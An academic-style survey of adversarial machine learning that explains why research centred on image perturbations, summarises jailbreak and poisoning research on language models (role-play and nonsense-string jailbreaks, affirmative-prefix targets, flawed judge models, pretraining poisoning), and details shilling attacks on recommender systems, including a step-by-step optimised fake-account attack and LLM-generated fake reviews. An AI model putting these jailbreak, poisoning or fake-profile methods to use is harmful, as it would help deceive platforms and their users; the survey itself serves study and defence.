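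One reason research concentrated on images is that small changes to a photograph leave its label correct. If an attack may change each pixel in 10,000 labelled photographs by up to 8 levels, the original labels still apply, so a program can score the attack without anyone checking the altered photographs. Researchers can test every new attack and defence this way and compare their results.

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) explains why this fails for tabular data. Changing a loan applicant's status from "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one value, but it is a good reason to refuse the loan, so a model that then refuses it has made no mistake. Columns can also depend on each other. If total debt is the sum of mortgage and credit card debt, an attack that changes only the total produces an impossible row, which a routine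 data check would catch. An applicant cannot change some values, such as a date of birth. Small changes to tables can still be real attacks, as when a fraud detector accepts a payment of 101 euros after rejecting one of 100, but no single limit on the size of a change makes sense for every column.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found only 53 studies that introduced or applied attacks on tabular models, although hospitals, banks and security teams rely on such models. Their search excluded papers mainly about defences, so the full literature is larger. They treat the difference between tabular data and images as a reason to design new attacks. That difference plausibly also kept researchers away, but this is an inference.

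Attacks on images are easy to show in print. A reader can look at two apparently identical pandas, read the labels "panda" and "gibbon", and understand the problem in seconds. A printed paper cannot play a recording, and judging an altered loan application takes some knowledge of lending. This is one of the few reasons for the focus on images that does not apply equally to speech. The explanation is purely an inference, and it probably accounts better for how the subject attracted newcomers than for why they stayed, since later papers mostly compare accuracy figures.

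**Open data and models.** In the FRAME dataset, white-box attacks make up about 55% of the records for vision and speech, while black-box attacks make up about 55% for language and cybersecurity and as much as 60% for communication networks. Shapira and colleagues suggest this is because models and data for vision and speech are easy to obtain, whereas those in the other fields are often proprietary. They were explaining the type of attack, so applying their explanation to the number of papers is a further inference.

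Akhtar and colleagues describe a practice that shows how much researchers rely on shared image data. In papers on transfer attacks, the attacker is supposed to know nothing about the target, yet researchers usually build the attack on one ImageNet model and test it on another. Both models were trained on the same photographs, so the attacker in effect knows the target's training data. Cheap, open data cannot fully explain the focus on images, however, because public tabular datasets are also plentiful and models for them are quick to train.

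**Cars and face recognition.** Many papers justify their work by the harm an attack could do. Akhtar and colleagues mention driver assistance and the use of face recognition at cash machines and to unlock phones. If these uses had driven the research, studies of them should have appeared early and in large numbers. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of attacks on the AI components of self-driving cars, found 53 papers that accounted for driving conditions. The first appeared in 2017 and 85% appeared after 2019, so there were only about eight by the end of 2019, when Carlini's list already had more than 1,000 papers.

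This comparison is somewhat unfair, because Shen and colleagues searched mainly leading venues and excluded attacks on digital images that nobody had shown to be feasible on a road. But Akhtar and colleagues also found less activity on physical attacks than on digital ones. They attribute this partly to the work of producing altered objects, which is slow and cumbersome and so poorly suited to a fast-moving field. Researchers seem to have chosen experiments more for convenience than for the danger the attacks posed. The stakes were also high for malware and fraud detectors, which already faced real attackers.

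Research on attacks on self-driving cars also concentrates on images. More than 86% of the work that Shen and colleagues reviewed targeted perception, the part of the system that interprets sensor data, and 60% of that targeted cameras. Nobody had studied attacks on the components that predict other vehicles' movements or plan the car's route. When Shen and colleagues tested attacks on stop sign detection in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, the results for the detector alone often contradicted those for the whole driving system. For example, failing to detect a distant sign may do no harm if the car detects it in time to brake.

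Akhtar and colleagues most directly link the focus on images to the discovery of adversarial examples in image classification. They write that most later attacks add some kind of change to an input because the first examples were made that way. They also attribute the continued popularity of image classifiers as targets partly to classification being a basic task in pattern recognition. But coming first was not enough to start a wave of research, since the gradient attack on PDF detectors was slightly earlier and had no comparable effect.

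The technical properties of images explain fairly well why they drew more research than malware and tabular data, but speech shares nearly all of those properties. Images most likely drew more research than speech for social reasons. For example, adversarial images were a surprising discovery that anyone could see, and a large community already shared the same models and test sets. Once many researchers were reporting accuracy on the same photographs with the same limit on perturbation size, newcomers had good reason to do the same.

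### The case against pixel budgets

The usual test assumes an attacker who receives a random image and may change each pixel slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found these rules in well over fifty recent papers on defences and asked who would be bound by them. One of the co-authors was Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to establish the small-change approach in 2014. They divided attackers by what they are free to do:

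- An attacker who needs an **indistinguishable** change must leave a given input looking exactly as it did.
- An attacker who must **preserve the content** can make obvious changes. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with it.
- An attacker who must avoid **suspicion** can create any input that looks normal, such as a disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards.
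- An attacker with a **payload** can create anything that still does its job, such as spam that advertises a product or malware that runs.
- An **unconstrained** attacker can present anything at all, for example to unlock a stolen phone.

Gilmer and colleagues found convincing examples of every kind of attack except the first, in which the change must be undetectable. A less noticeable change may help an attacker, but they could not find a real product or service where the attacker needed an undetectable one. They made an exception for some earlier work on spam, which gave a realistic reason for limiting the number of changed features.

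"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) examined the examples that papers on defences used as motivation. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Cars therefore have to cope with missing signs. Malware authors can rewrite or encrypt their code as much as they like, so they have no reason to start from a random malicious file and change only a few features. Someone trying to pass for another person at a guarded checkpoint would prefer a good prosthetic mask to printed spectacles, because the mask might fool the guard as well as the camera.

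The budget is also a poor measure of what people notice. If an image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, it looks the same, but every pixel has changed by 255 levels, far more than the usual limit of 8. With a budget on total distance, two altered images can be equally far from the original even though one looks almost unchanged and the other looks badly damaged.

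Gilmer and colleagues doubted that a sign classifier should give up accuracy on ordinary signs to resist tiny changes. Bunzel's ImageNet figures show how large this trade-off can be. The most robust model is 12.2 points less accurate than the best ordinary model on unaltered images and 62.1 points more accurate on attacked ones, assuming the ordinary model gets all of those wrong. The robust model therefore makes fewer errors overall only when attacks make up more than about 16% of images, or about 12% if the loss on unaltered images is 8.5 points, the average gap between models of the same design. Few systems face so many attacks. However, this calculation counts all errors equally, and an error that an attacker chooses can do much more harm than a random one.

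*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) similarly says it remains unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed vision systems, and adds that attackers have methods besides adversarial examples.

### Do real attackers use gradients?

In 2022 Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from industry and academia made a related criticism, that "real attackers don't compute gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack. The phishing pages described earlier fit this view, since their makers used no optimisation.

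*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) explains why gradients are of little use for attacking network intrusion detectors. Outsiders cannot see the model's parameters, and the detector is not designed to answer their queries. The features are also closely related, so an attacker cannot freely change one without affecting others. An attacker can make simple, blind changes to the traffic without access to the model or queries to it.

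This evidence is limited because defenders usually see the altered input and not the method that produced it, so an attacker who used gradients on a surrogate model might leave no trace of them. Gradient attacks can also be useful tests even if nobody uses them in practice. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that uses gradients to find promising places to change a file, then tries many candidate changes and keeps the best. An attacker without gradients could do the same with randomly chosen candidates but would need more trials, so a gradient attack gives some idea of what a patient attacker could eventually find.

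*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises several surveys of practitioners on whether companies worry about these attacks. Interviews at 28 organisations found that most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. In a study of 72 practitioners, awareness of security and privacy threats was low because making the product work came first. Another study, with 21 interviews, attributed this to a lack of exposure to the subject and its tools. Bieringer and colleagues found that people in small companies often confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems.

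Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals. Those with a background in cybersecurity tended to worry more about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning was not clearly related to concern. The p-values were 0.017 for security education and 0.035 for security work experience, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for the six comparisons in that analysis. With so few participants, the result is only suggestive.

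These surveys measure awareness and skills, so they cannot show how often attacks happen. A company that does not look for attacks on its models will report few of them. But the surveys do make it less likely that demand from industry led to the thousands of papers on altered images.

### Why researchers kept the simple test

Defenders of pixel budgets usually concede that the budgets are unrealistic, but argue that everyone knew they were a simplification. In their view, researchers used them because the problem was hard enough to drive progress and because a secure model would have to solve it anyway. A classifier that fails when each pixel changes by 8 levels will also fail against an attacker who can make those changes and larger ones. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes this argument among its "alternative views".

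The argument works for attackers who can submit image files directly, such as someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter. It is weaker for cameras, because someone with a sticker cannot set the value of each pixel. A car could in principle be safe from every feasible sticker and still fail the pixel test. Passing the test also does not show that the car can handle a sign that someone has knocked over.

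The simple test has a better record as a scientific tool. Because its rules were exact, Carlini, Tramèr and others could prove that particular defences failed, and Cohen and colleagues could prove that randomised smoothing worked within its stated radius. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that small changes are worth studying for reasons unrelated to security, but objected to papers that claimed a security benefit without describing a realistic attacker.

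### Language models as a test of the explanations

Language models offer researchers few of the conveniences that images do. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that attacks on these models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on classifiers. The title of the expanded 2026 version states that the field "is not making any progress" on language models.

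Success is easier to define for attacks on image classifiers than for attacks on language models. An image attack succeeds if the label is wrong and the change to the image is within a set limit. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developer has tried to prevent, and there is no formal definition of which content is harmful. It is also hard to say which inputs should count as attacks. If a user asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence and it does, the output is harmful but the user has learned nothing.

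Researchers limited how much an attacker could change an image because the right answer depends on the input. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog and the classifier answers "dog", the classifier has made no error. Such a limit would help little with language models. A model should refuse to explain how to build a bomb however the request is worded, so there is no original input to stay close to. Attackers can use role-play, very long prompts or strings of nonsense. In some threat models they can also retrain the model, which would make the image problem trivial because the attacker could train the classifier to be wrong.

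Finding the strongest attack is harder too. Gradients are less effective because text is discrete, and the loss does not measure harm directly. Researchers often use a substitute goal, such as making the model begin its reply with "Sure, I can help you with that", but a model can begin that way and then say nothing useful. Rando and colleagues, citing a 2024 study, report that people still find better attacks by hand than automated methods do. AI agents have since devised stronger automated attacks, as *Claudini* showed.

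Evaluation often depends on a second language model that judges whether a reply is harmful. Many of these judges count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters replies with a similar judge can get a nearly perfect score simply because the two make the same mistakes. A model that refuses everything would also look safe, so researchers have to measure usefulness as well, across an open-ended range of tasks. Companies update their models without announcing it, so a second team may be unable to repeat an experiment on the same system.

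Studying attacks on training data raises similar problems. To measure the effect of poisoned examples, researchers would ideally train one model with them and another without them, but a single training run of a large language model can cost millions of dollars. It is also difficult to tell whether a text was even in the training data, because a model that knows the plot of a Harry Potter novel may have learned it from reviews.

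The opposing view is that the work looks harder because researchers have turned to real security problems. They could have devised a simple test for language models too, such as one that lets attackers add only a prefix of fixed length, but most chose not to. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating a serious vulnerability is useful even when nobody can define the harm exactly. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrow problems with formal rules, like the limits on pixel changes once used for images. They also caution that newer models may resist typical attacks better while remaining almost as vulnerable to the worst ones.

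The move to language models counts against several explanations for the earlier focus on images. Text is no less discrete now than in 2021, when papers on language were rare. Many leading language models are closed, and the right answer to a slightly changed prompt is not known in advance. Researchers moved to these models anyway, which suggests that they mainly follow whichever models are most prominent. Language models do keep one advantage of images, since anyone can type a prompt into a chatbot and read the reply, although judging whether the instructions in it would work may take an expert.

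The convenience of images seems to explain how researchers worked better than it explains why so many of them chose images. Pixel values can be changed in tiny steps without changing the correct label, so researchers could agree on a limit for how much an attacker may alter an image, rank defences under that limit and disprove claims about them. Researchers who applied the same methods to graphs had to decide what counts as a small change to a graph.

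## Fake profiles in recommender systems, studied since 2002

Researchers began attacking recommender systems in 2002, about a decade before anyone fooled a deep image classifier. A recommender system suggests films, products or other items to each user based on what its users have rated, bought or clicked, so anyone who opens an account can add to its training data. A film producer can create fake accounts that rate a new film highly, and the system may then recommend it to real people. Early papers called this kind of poisoning attack profile injection or shilling, after the shill who poses as a satisfied customer. An attack meant to raise an item's standing is called a "push", and one meant to lower it is a "nuke". The attacker's limits are the number of fake accounts and the number of ratings each one gives.

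Ratings count as profile injection only when they come from false identities. In autumn 2008, many players used Amazon's page for the video game Spore to complain about its copy protection. Their ratings probably skewed recommendations for a while, but they were not profile injection because they came from real people. No automatic method can reliably tell a protest from an honest low opinion.

### How two fake neighbours change a prediction

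Collaborative filtering uses the opinions of people with similar tastes to predict what someone will think of an item. In the user-based version, the system compares that person's ratings with everyone else's and finds the nearest neighbours, the most similar users who have rated the item. The usual measure of similarity is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two people's ratings rise and fall together perfectly and −1 when they are exactly opposed.

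Suppose Ana has rated four films, and the system uses three neighbours to predict her rating of a fifth.

| Profile | Ratings of the four films | Similarity to Ana | Rating of the fifth film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5, 4, 1, 2 | – | ? |
| Ben | 4, 5, 1, 2 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Carla | 4, 5, 2, 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Dev | 5, 2, 1, 4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Two fake profiles | 5, 4, 1, 2 | 1.0 | 5 |

Before the attack, Ana's neighbours are Ben, Carla and Dev, and their average rating of 2.33 is too low for the system to recommend the film to her. The fake profiles match her tastes exactly, so they replace Carla and Dev as neighbours. The three ratings are now 5, 5 and 2, which average 4, so the system recommends the film.

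Most user-based systems refine this average, because some people rate everything highly. In a formula that Paul Resnick and colleagues introduced in 1994, the predicted rating of item i by user u is

p(u, i) = r̄ᵤ + Σ w(u, v) [r(v, i) − r̄ᵥ] / Σ |w(u, v)|

where the sums run over the neighbours v, w is the similarity, and r̄ is a person's average rating. Each neighbour contributes only the amount by which they liked the film more or less than they usually like films. With this formula, Ana's prediction rises from 2.4 to 3.9.

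An attacker who only opens accounts and gives the target five stars will fail against such a system, as the lecture slides *Attacks on collaborative recommender systems* point out. An account with no other ratings is not similar to any other account, so it never becomes a neighbour. Attackers therefore add other ratings to make their fake profiles similar to those of real users.

### The first studies

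O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2002), in *Promoting Recommendations*, argued that researchers had compared the accuracy of many collaborative filtering algorithms but had neglected their robustness. They proposed a definition of robustness, then described and tested several attacks by malicious users. They cited work on information filtering and the robustness of knowledge-based systems but none from computer security, which suggests that the subject started independently of that field.

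They measured an attack by the share of predictions for the target items that failed to reach the extreme rating the attacker wanted. Lam and Riedl objected in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004) that an attacker can usually keep an item off a recommendation list without forcing its predicted rating down to the minimum. In a longer study published in 2004, O'Mahony and others instead used the average change in predicted rating. Both push and nuke attacks succeeded against a user-based system, but fake profiles with few ratings had little effect on systems that discount similarities based on few shared items. A common form of this discount cuts the measured similarity of two users to a fifth of its value if they have rated only 10 of the same items.

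The study of fake profiles in recommender systems is usually dated from 2002, though there is a modest case for 2000. That year Chrysanthos Dellarocas studied unfair ratings in online trading communities such as eBay, and Lam and Riedl later based their own attacks on his work. The defence he proposed resembled collaborative filtering, but he was mainly concerned with reputation systems, which tell buyers how far to trust a seller, so 2002 is still the better date for recommender systems in the ordinary sense.

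Lam and Riedl, who ran the MovieLens film recommender at the University of Minnesota, tested attacks on about a million of its ratings, from 7,463 users on 3,404 films. They chose 22 target films, from unreleased titles to long-standing favourites, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake users who gave all the targets the highest or lowest rating. The fake users also rated every other film. "RandomBots" drew those ratings from a normal distribution around 3.6, the system-wide average, while "AverageBots" drew them from a distribution around each film's own average.

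They attacked two algorithms. One was the user-based method with 20 neighbours. The other was item-based, which predicts a user's opinion of a film from that user's own ratings of similar films:

p(u, i) = Σ s(i, j) r(u, j) / Σ |s(i, j)|

Here s(i, j) is the similarity between films i and j, which the system computes from users' ratings of both. MovieLens users typically looked at no more than 40 recommendations, so Lam and Riedl also counted how many target films appeared in each user's top 40. The table shows the results of push attacks with 100 fake users. The counts are calculated from the percentage changes Lam and Riedl reported.

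| Fake users | User-based: rise in predicted rating | User-based: targets in top 40 | Item-based: rise in predicted rating | Item-based: targets in top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.57 | – | 0.24 |
| 100 RandomBots | 0.83 | 10.0 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| 100 AverageBots | 1.30 | 11.5 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Fake accounts equal to 1.3% of the user base put more than half of the target films into the average user's top 40 under the user-based method. Even 25 AverageBots raised the films' predicted ratings by about one point. The item-based method was much more resistant, and Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer it. But with this method, an attack with 100 RandomBots meant to demote the target films made them appear in the top 40 more often than before, and Lam and Riedl could not explain why.

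Films with few ratings were the easiest to push into the user-based algorithm's top 40 recommendations. New products also have few ratings, and they are often the ones sellers most want to promote. Lam and Riedl suggested giving new items initial ratings from professional critics or trusted volunteers.

An operator watching overall accuracy might easily have missed the attacks, since none raised the average prediction error by more than 0.023 on the five-point scale. But each fake user had rated all 3,404 films, which a count of ratings per account would reveal. Lam and Riedl had not tried to hide the fake users, so they had shown that the attacks worked but not that the attacks would go unnoticed.

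### What the attacker has to know

Later researchers divided a fake profile into the target item, a few "selected" items chosen to suit the type of attack, and "filler" items that make the profile look normal. The standard attacks differ mainly in the ratings they give the selected and filler items, and therefore in what the attacker must know.

| Profile type | Ratings given to other items | What the attacker must know |
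|---|---|---|
| Random | Random ratings around the system's overall average | The overall average and spread |
| Average | Ratings around each item's own average | The average rating of every filler item |
| Bandwagon | Top ratings for a few bestsellers, random ratings for the fillers | Which items are famous |
| Segment | Top ratings for items that a chosen audience likes, lowest ratings for the fillers | What that audience likes |

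The average attack requires less knowledge than it seems to, because many sites display average ratings and attackers need far fewer fillers than Lam and Riedl used. On a smaller MovieLens dataset with 943 users and 1,682 films, profiles that rated 3% of the films could move an average film to the top of the scale under the user-based method. Bandwagon profiles, which rate bestsellers, did almost as well without any data from the system, because most users have rated those bestsellers too. They put the target into more recommendation lists than the average attack did.

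Bamshad Mobasher and colleagues designed the segment attack in 2005 to overcome the resistance of item-based systems. Suppose the target is a new horror film. The fake users give five stars to it and to *Alien*, *Psycho* and *The Shining*, and one star to everything else. The new film and the classics then have similar ratings, so the system predicts that anyone who loved the classics will rate the new film highly. With fake profiles equal to 1% of the user base, the attack reached about as many top-10 lists as the average attack did with 10%. It is also harder to notice, because people who dislike horror films are less likely to see the recommendation and complain.

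An attacker who knows the algorithm can do better. Resnick's formula uses how far a profile's rating of the target exceeds that profile's average, so a fake profile has more effect if it rates everything else low. O'Mahony and colleagues designed the "popular" attack, in which the profile rates well-liked fillers 2 and less-liked fillers 1. In the example above, the fake ratings become 2, 2, 1 and 1. Their correlation with Ana's ratings is still 0.95, so the fake profiles remain her nearest neighbours. But five stars is now 2.8 above their average instead of 1.6, and the prediction for Ana rises to 4.6. The attacker needs to know only which films people generally prefer, not Ana's ratings. With fake profiles equal to 2% of the user base, this attack put the target into 65% of top-10 lists, compared with 3% for an average attack of the same size.

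These results made secrecy look like a weak defence. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that attacks could succeed when the attacker knew very little about the ratings.

The most effective nuke attack against the user-based method gave the target the lowest rating and a random selection of other items the highest. It needed no knowledge of the system and shifted predictions almost twice as far as the average attack, but the same design with the ratings reversed was a poor way to push an item. This difference arose partly because low ratings are rare in MovieLens, so a few of them have a large effect.

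### Detecting fake profiles

Attackers want their fake profiles to be influential, and influential profiles tend to look unusual, so detectors look for unusual profiles. In 2005 Paul-Alexandru Chirita and colleagues scored each profile on signs such as how far its ratings strayed from the items' averages and how closely it resembled its nearest neighbours. In 2006 Robin Burke and colleagues trained classifiers on similar measurements. A support vector machine removed the effect of average attacks smaller than 10% of the user base. It also wrongly removed some real profiles, which raised the prediction error by less than 0.05.

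Other detectors look for groups of fake profiles, because one fake profile has little effect and an attacker usually creates many in the same way. Bhaskar Mehta and colleagues computed the covariance between every pair of profiles, which is high when two users' ratings vary together, and searched for the group with the highest total covariance. Their detector found random, average and bandwagon profiles very accurately, even when all three were mixed together. However, in the tests they gave the detector the number of fake profiles to look for, which a real operator would not know.

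In 2009 Neil Hurley, Zunping Cheng and Mi Zhang worked out why the detector worked. Attackers had picked the filler items for their fake profiles at random from the whole catalogue, whereas real people mostly rate popular items. An attacker could therefore evade the detector by picking fillers only from the most popular items. The researchers then built statistical models of real and fake rating behaviour that also caught this version of the attack. Attackers and defenders could each adapt to the other, as they did with spam filters in the same decade.

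False alarms are a serious problem because fake profiles are rare. If a site has 10,000 real users and 100 fake ones, a detector that catches every fake but wrongly flags 5% of real users will remove 500 real people. Some methods also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. One method, which splits each user's neighbours into two clusters and discards the suspicious one, raised prediction error by about 10% on clean data.

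Researchers also looked for algorithms that would tolerate fake profiles. Grouping similar users and predicting from each group's average made the average attack much less effective, though predictions were slightly less accurate (an error of 0.75 or 0.76, compared with 0.74 for the standard method). Cheng and Hurley then defeated this defence with profiles varied so that they did not fall into one group. In 2007 Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami proposed an "influence limiter", which gives each account a reputation that grows when its ratings help to predict other people's and shrinks when they do not. An account with little reputation has little influence, and they proved that a given number of fake accounts can therefore do only a bounded amount of harm, although the limiter's effect on accuracy remained unclear. The guarantee came twelve years before randomised smoothing took its standard form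 for images.

### Adversarial machine learning reaches recommenders

Until the mid-2010s, attackers in these studies mostly followed fixed recipes. In 2016 Bo Li and colleagues treated the choice of fake ratings as an optimisation problem, the nested one that poisoning attacks had already posed for other models, and used gradients to solve it. Their target was matrix factorisation, which represents each user and each item by a short list of numbers, or vector. The predicted rating is

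r̂ᵤᵢ = pᵤ · qᵢ

where pᵤ is the user's vector and qᵢ the item's. Training adjusts all the vectors until the predictions fit the known ratings. Fake ratings therefore move the item vectors, which in turn change the predictions for real users.

According to a comparison in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), this attack requires knowledge of the full set of ratings, the type of model and its parameters. An attack published in 2017 requires far less knowledge. It exploits "people who viewed this also viewed" lists, which a site builds by counting how often the same visitors view two items. Suppose the last item on a popular camera's list shares 300 visitors with the camera. In the simplest such system, an attacker can get an unknown tripod onto the list by having 301 fake visitors view both the camera and the tripod. The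 attacker can plan this from the lists the site displays, and the fake visitors never have to rate anything.

Minghong Fang and colleagues attacked graph-based recommenders in 2018. In these systems, users and items are the nodes of a graph, and each rating or purchase is an edge between a user and an item. The system scores items by how strongly they are connected to a user through other users and items. Each fake user is a new node, and the attacker chooses which items to connect it to. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems*, explain that such attacks follow gradients through the process that spreads scores across the graph. Unlike attacks on node classification, which try to make a model mislabel a node, these attacks try to make an item rank highly for many users.

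In 2020 Fang and others studied attacks on the short lists of top recommendations that matrix factorisation produces. Hai Huang and colleagues attacked deep-learning recommenders in 2021 with a method that requires the attacker to know the type of model. Other researchers used reinforcement learning so that an attacker without access to the model could try different fake behaviour and learn from the resulting recommendations.

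By then some researchers saw the older subject as a branch of the newer one. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles*, called shilling a specific application of adversarial attacks to recommenders, although shilling research is the older of the two if the adversarial attacks in question are those on deep networks. They gave three reasons why methods for images do not carry over directly:

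- A recommendation depends on many users' ratings, so an attacker has to inject many ratings to change it, and these may also affect people the attacker did not mean to reach.
- The attacker usually cannot see the model and so has no gradients to follow.
- The attacker may have several aims at once, such as promoting one product to a certain group while demoting its competitors.

The lack of gradients is a weaker reason than the others, because attackers of image classifiers often lack them too and use surrogate models instead. The dependence on many users' ratings is a more fundamental difference, and it arises because these attacks poison the training data, while most attacks on images alter only the input to be classified.

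Recommender data is also discrete, since a user has either bought a product or not. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *RecAD*, note that gradient attacks therefore search over fractional values and round them at the end, which loses some of the benefit. They also describe newer attacks that train a neural network to generate the fake profiles. One such attack, by Lin and colleagues, takes real profiles as templates, keeps some of their ratings as fillers and uses a generative adversarial network to produce realistic ratings for the selected items. Because the fillers come from real people, the fake profiles have varied and plausible tastes, and a leading detector could barely find them.

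### One optimised attack, step by step

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, tried to reduce the number of fake accounts an attack needs. They say attacks usually need fake accounts equal to more than 1% of a site's users, or 10,000 accounts on a site with a million. Their attacker can obtain part of the site's data, or similar public data, but does not know what model the site uses. The attacker promotes the target item through a "trigger", another item that is easier to recommend.

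1. The attacker trains a surrogate matrix factorisation model on the available data.
2. For each candidate trigger, the attacker takes one optimisation step towards promoting it and measures how much the attack's loss falls. The item with the largest fall becomes the trigger. It might be a thriller that many of the intended readers would enjoy.
3. The attacker creates fake users with random purchases and adds both the thriller and the obscure book to their profiles.
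4. The attacker retrains the surrogate on the real and fake data together, then computes the gradient of

   L = α L_target + (1 − α) L_trigger

   with respect to the fake purchases. Each term is small when the surrogate recommends that item to the intended readers, and α is 0.5, so both items count equally.
5. The attacker changes the fake purchases in the direction that lowers L, makes sure that each is still either a purchase or not, and restores the pairing of the two books. The attacker repeats steps 4 and 5 for 50 rounds, then registers the finished profiles on the real site.

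A small example shows why the pairing helps. Suppose a reader's vector is (1, 0), the thriller's is (0.9, 0.2) and the obscure book's is (0.1, 0.8). The model scores the thriller 0.9 for this reader and the obscure book 0.1. When the model trains on fake users who bought both books, moving the books' vectors closer together can improve its fit to those purchases. If the obscure book moves to (0.5, 0.7), its score for the reader rises to 0.5 without any new activity by the reader. The segment attack of 2005 used the same kind of association, but its designer chose the companion items by judgment rather than by measuring which would work best.

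Mao and colleagues tested the attack with fake users equal to 0.1% of the users in the attacker's half of the data. The table gives the percentage of intended users who saw the target among their top 20 recommendations when the site also used matrix factorisation.

| Dataset | Fake users | No attack | Earlier attack | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.14% |
| Amazon arts and crafts | 9 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.73% |
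| Steam video games | 15 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens | 3 | 5.36% | 5.57% | 6.51% |

The attack clearly beat the earlier one with very few accounts, but the effects were small. All the percentages for Amazon books are multiples of about 0.095%, which suggests a test group of about 1,050 people, of whom 12 saw the book. The MovieLens result is less certain because the figure was 5.82% instead of 5.36% in a separate set of runs without any attack, so about half of the apparent gain could be ordinary variation.

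Matrix factorisation was also the easiest case for the attacker, because the site's model had the same settings as the surrogate. The attack transferred unevenly to other models. For arts and crafts, it reached 0.78% of the intended users on one neural recommender and 0.11% on another.

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that an attack that needs fewer accounts can still be detected. If every fake user buys the same odd pair of items, the repeated pair is a clue. They therefore also tried a version in which only some of the fake profiles contain both items, which keeps part of the effect.

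### Fake reviews and language models

Many recommenders now read text as well as ratings, so an account that gives only ratings may have less influence on them. Yang and colleagues designed RAGAN, an attack that writes a review for each fake rating. In earlier work they had used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but its reviews were often repetitive, contradictory or factually wrong. RAGAN uses newer models that can also process product images. It retrieves suitable examples to guide the model and adjusts the style of the text. It then uses a surrogate recommender to estimate whether the profiles would promote the target, and a detector to check whether they look fake.

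Yang and colleagues report that RAGAN transfers better between recommenders and is harder to detect than earlier attacks. It also needs only part of the site's data, whereas they list most of the attacks they compare it with as needing all of it. This overstates how much data the simplest attacks need. Bandwagon profiles are listed as requiring the complete table of ratings, although they were designed so that an attacker could guess the bestsellers instead. But generated reviews do remove one practical obstacle, since writing hundreds of believable reviews by hand takes time.

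An attacker may not need fake accounts if the recommender uses product descriptions, because sellers write those themselves and can add, remove or replace words to get a better ranking. Wang, Gao and colleagues' survey describes such attacks, and others that use image generators to make product photographs that look almost unchanged but rank higher. Changing the text or picture after training is evasion rather than poisoning, and it resembles the attacks on image classifiers much more closely than shilling does.

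Recommenders built on large language models are likely to be exposed to such changes because they take text as input. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, count attacks on them among the newest work, which earlier surveys had not covered. These recommenders can also inherit a weakness from the general model they are built on. If an attacker poisons that model's pretraining, the weakness carries over to every recommender a company later builds on it.

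### Evidence from real platforms

The evidence of attacks on real recommenders is weaker than the literature suggests. Lin et al. and Yang et al. both write that Sony, Amazon and eBay have reported shilling attacks. Lin et al. cite Lam and Riedl, who instead describe Sony Pictures as the culprit. The company admitted in June 2001 that it had promoted films with quotations from critics who did not exist, which did not involve a recommender system. On eBay, some users bought good feedback to improve their own reputations, which is manipulation of a rating system but hardly of personalised recommendations. Only the Amazon case fits well, since the company had found at least twice that people were abusing its recommenders.

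Lam and Riedl also looked for attacks on their own site, MovieLens, after a long-standing user became convinced that people were shilling new films. They found no evidence of it, but MovieLens sells nothing, so an attacker would have had less to gain there than on a shopping site.

Experiments on live services have shown more directly that manipulation is possible. Xingyu Xing and colleagues ran such experiments, as did Guolei Yang and colleagues, who designed the 2017 attack on "also viewed" lists. They changed what YouTube, Google Search, Amazon and Yelp, among other services, recommended. These results show that the services were vulnerable at the time, but not how often anyone exploited them. Companies have been reluctant to disclose weaknesses they find in their systems, so outsiders don't know how closely the fake profiles in real attacks resemble those in the literature.

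Laboratory tests also make parts of an attack easier than they would be in practice. Researchers usually add the fake profiles to a saved dataset and retrain the model. On a real site, the attacker would first have to get past registration limits, phone number checks and software that looks for automated behaviour. The fake users would also have to act at plausible times, because some detectors examine when ratings arrive. Attackers may also struggle to gather enough data. In one simulation, attackers who collected public information from a mid-sized recommender could identify up to 65% of users' neighbours, but this was not enough for a successful attack.

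The datasets used to study these attacks are small and unusually clean. *RecAD*, a library of standard code for comparing attacks and defences, uses three datasets, the largest with about 55,000 users, and keeps only users and items with at least 10 interactions. This filtering removes much of what a real recommender has to handle, including the new products that Lam and Riedl found easiest to promote. Wang, Ye and colleagues built the library because researchers had used different data, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and measures of success, which made their results hard to compare.

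Tests that retrain the model only once may understate the harm, because they cannot capture how a push might change real users' later ratings. Dan Cosley and colleagues found in 2003 that people shift their own ratings towards the prediction a system shows them. A successful push could therefore lead real users to rate the item higher, and those ratings would remain after the operator deleted the fake accounts.

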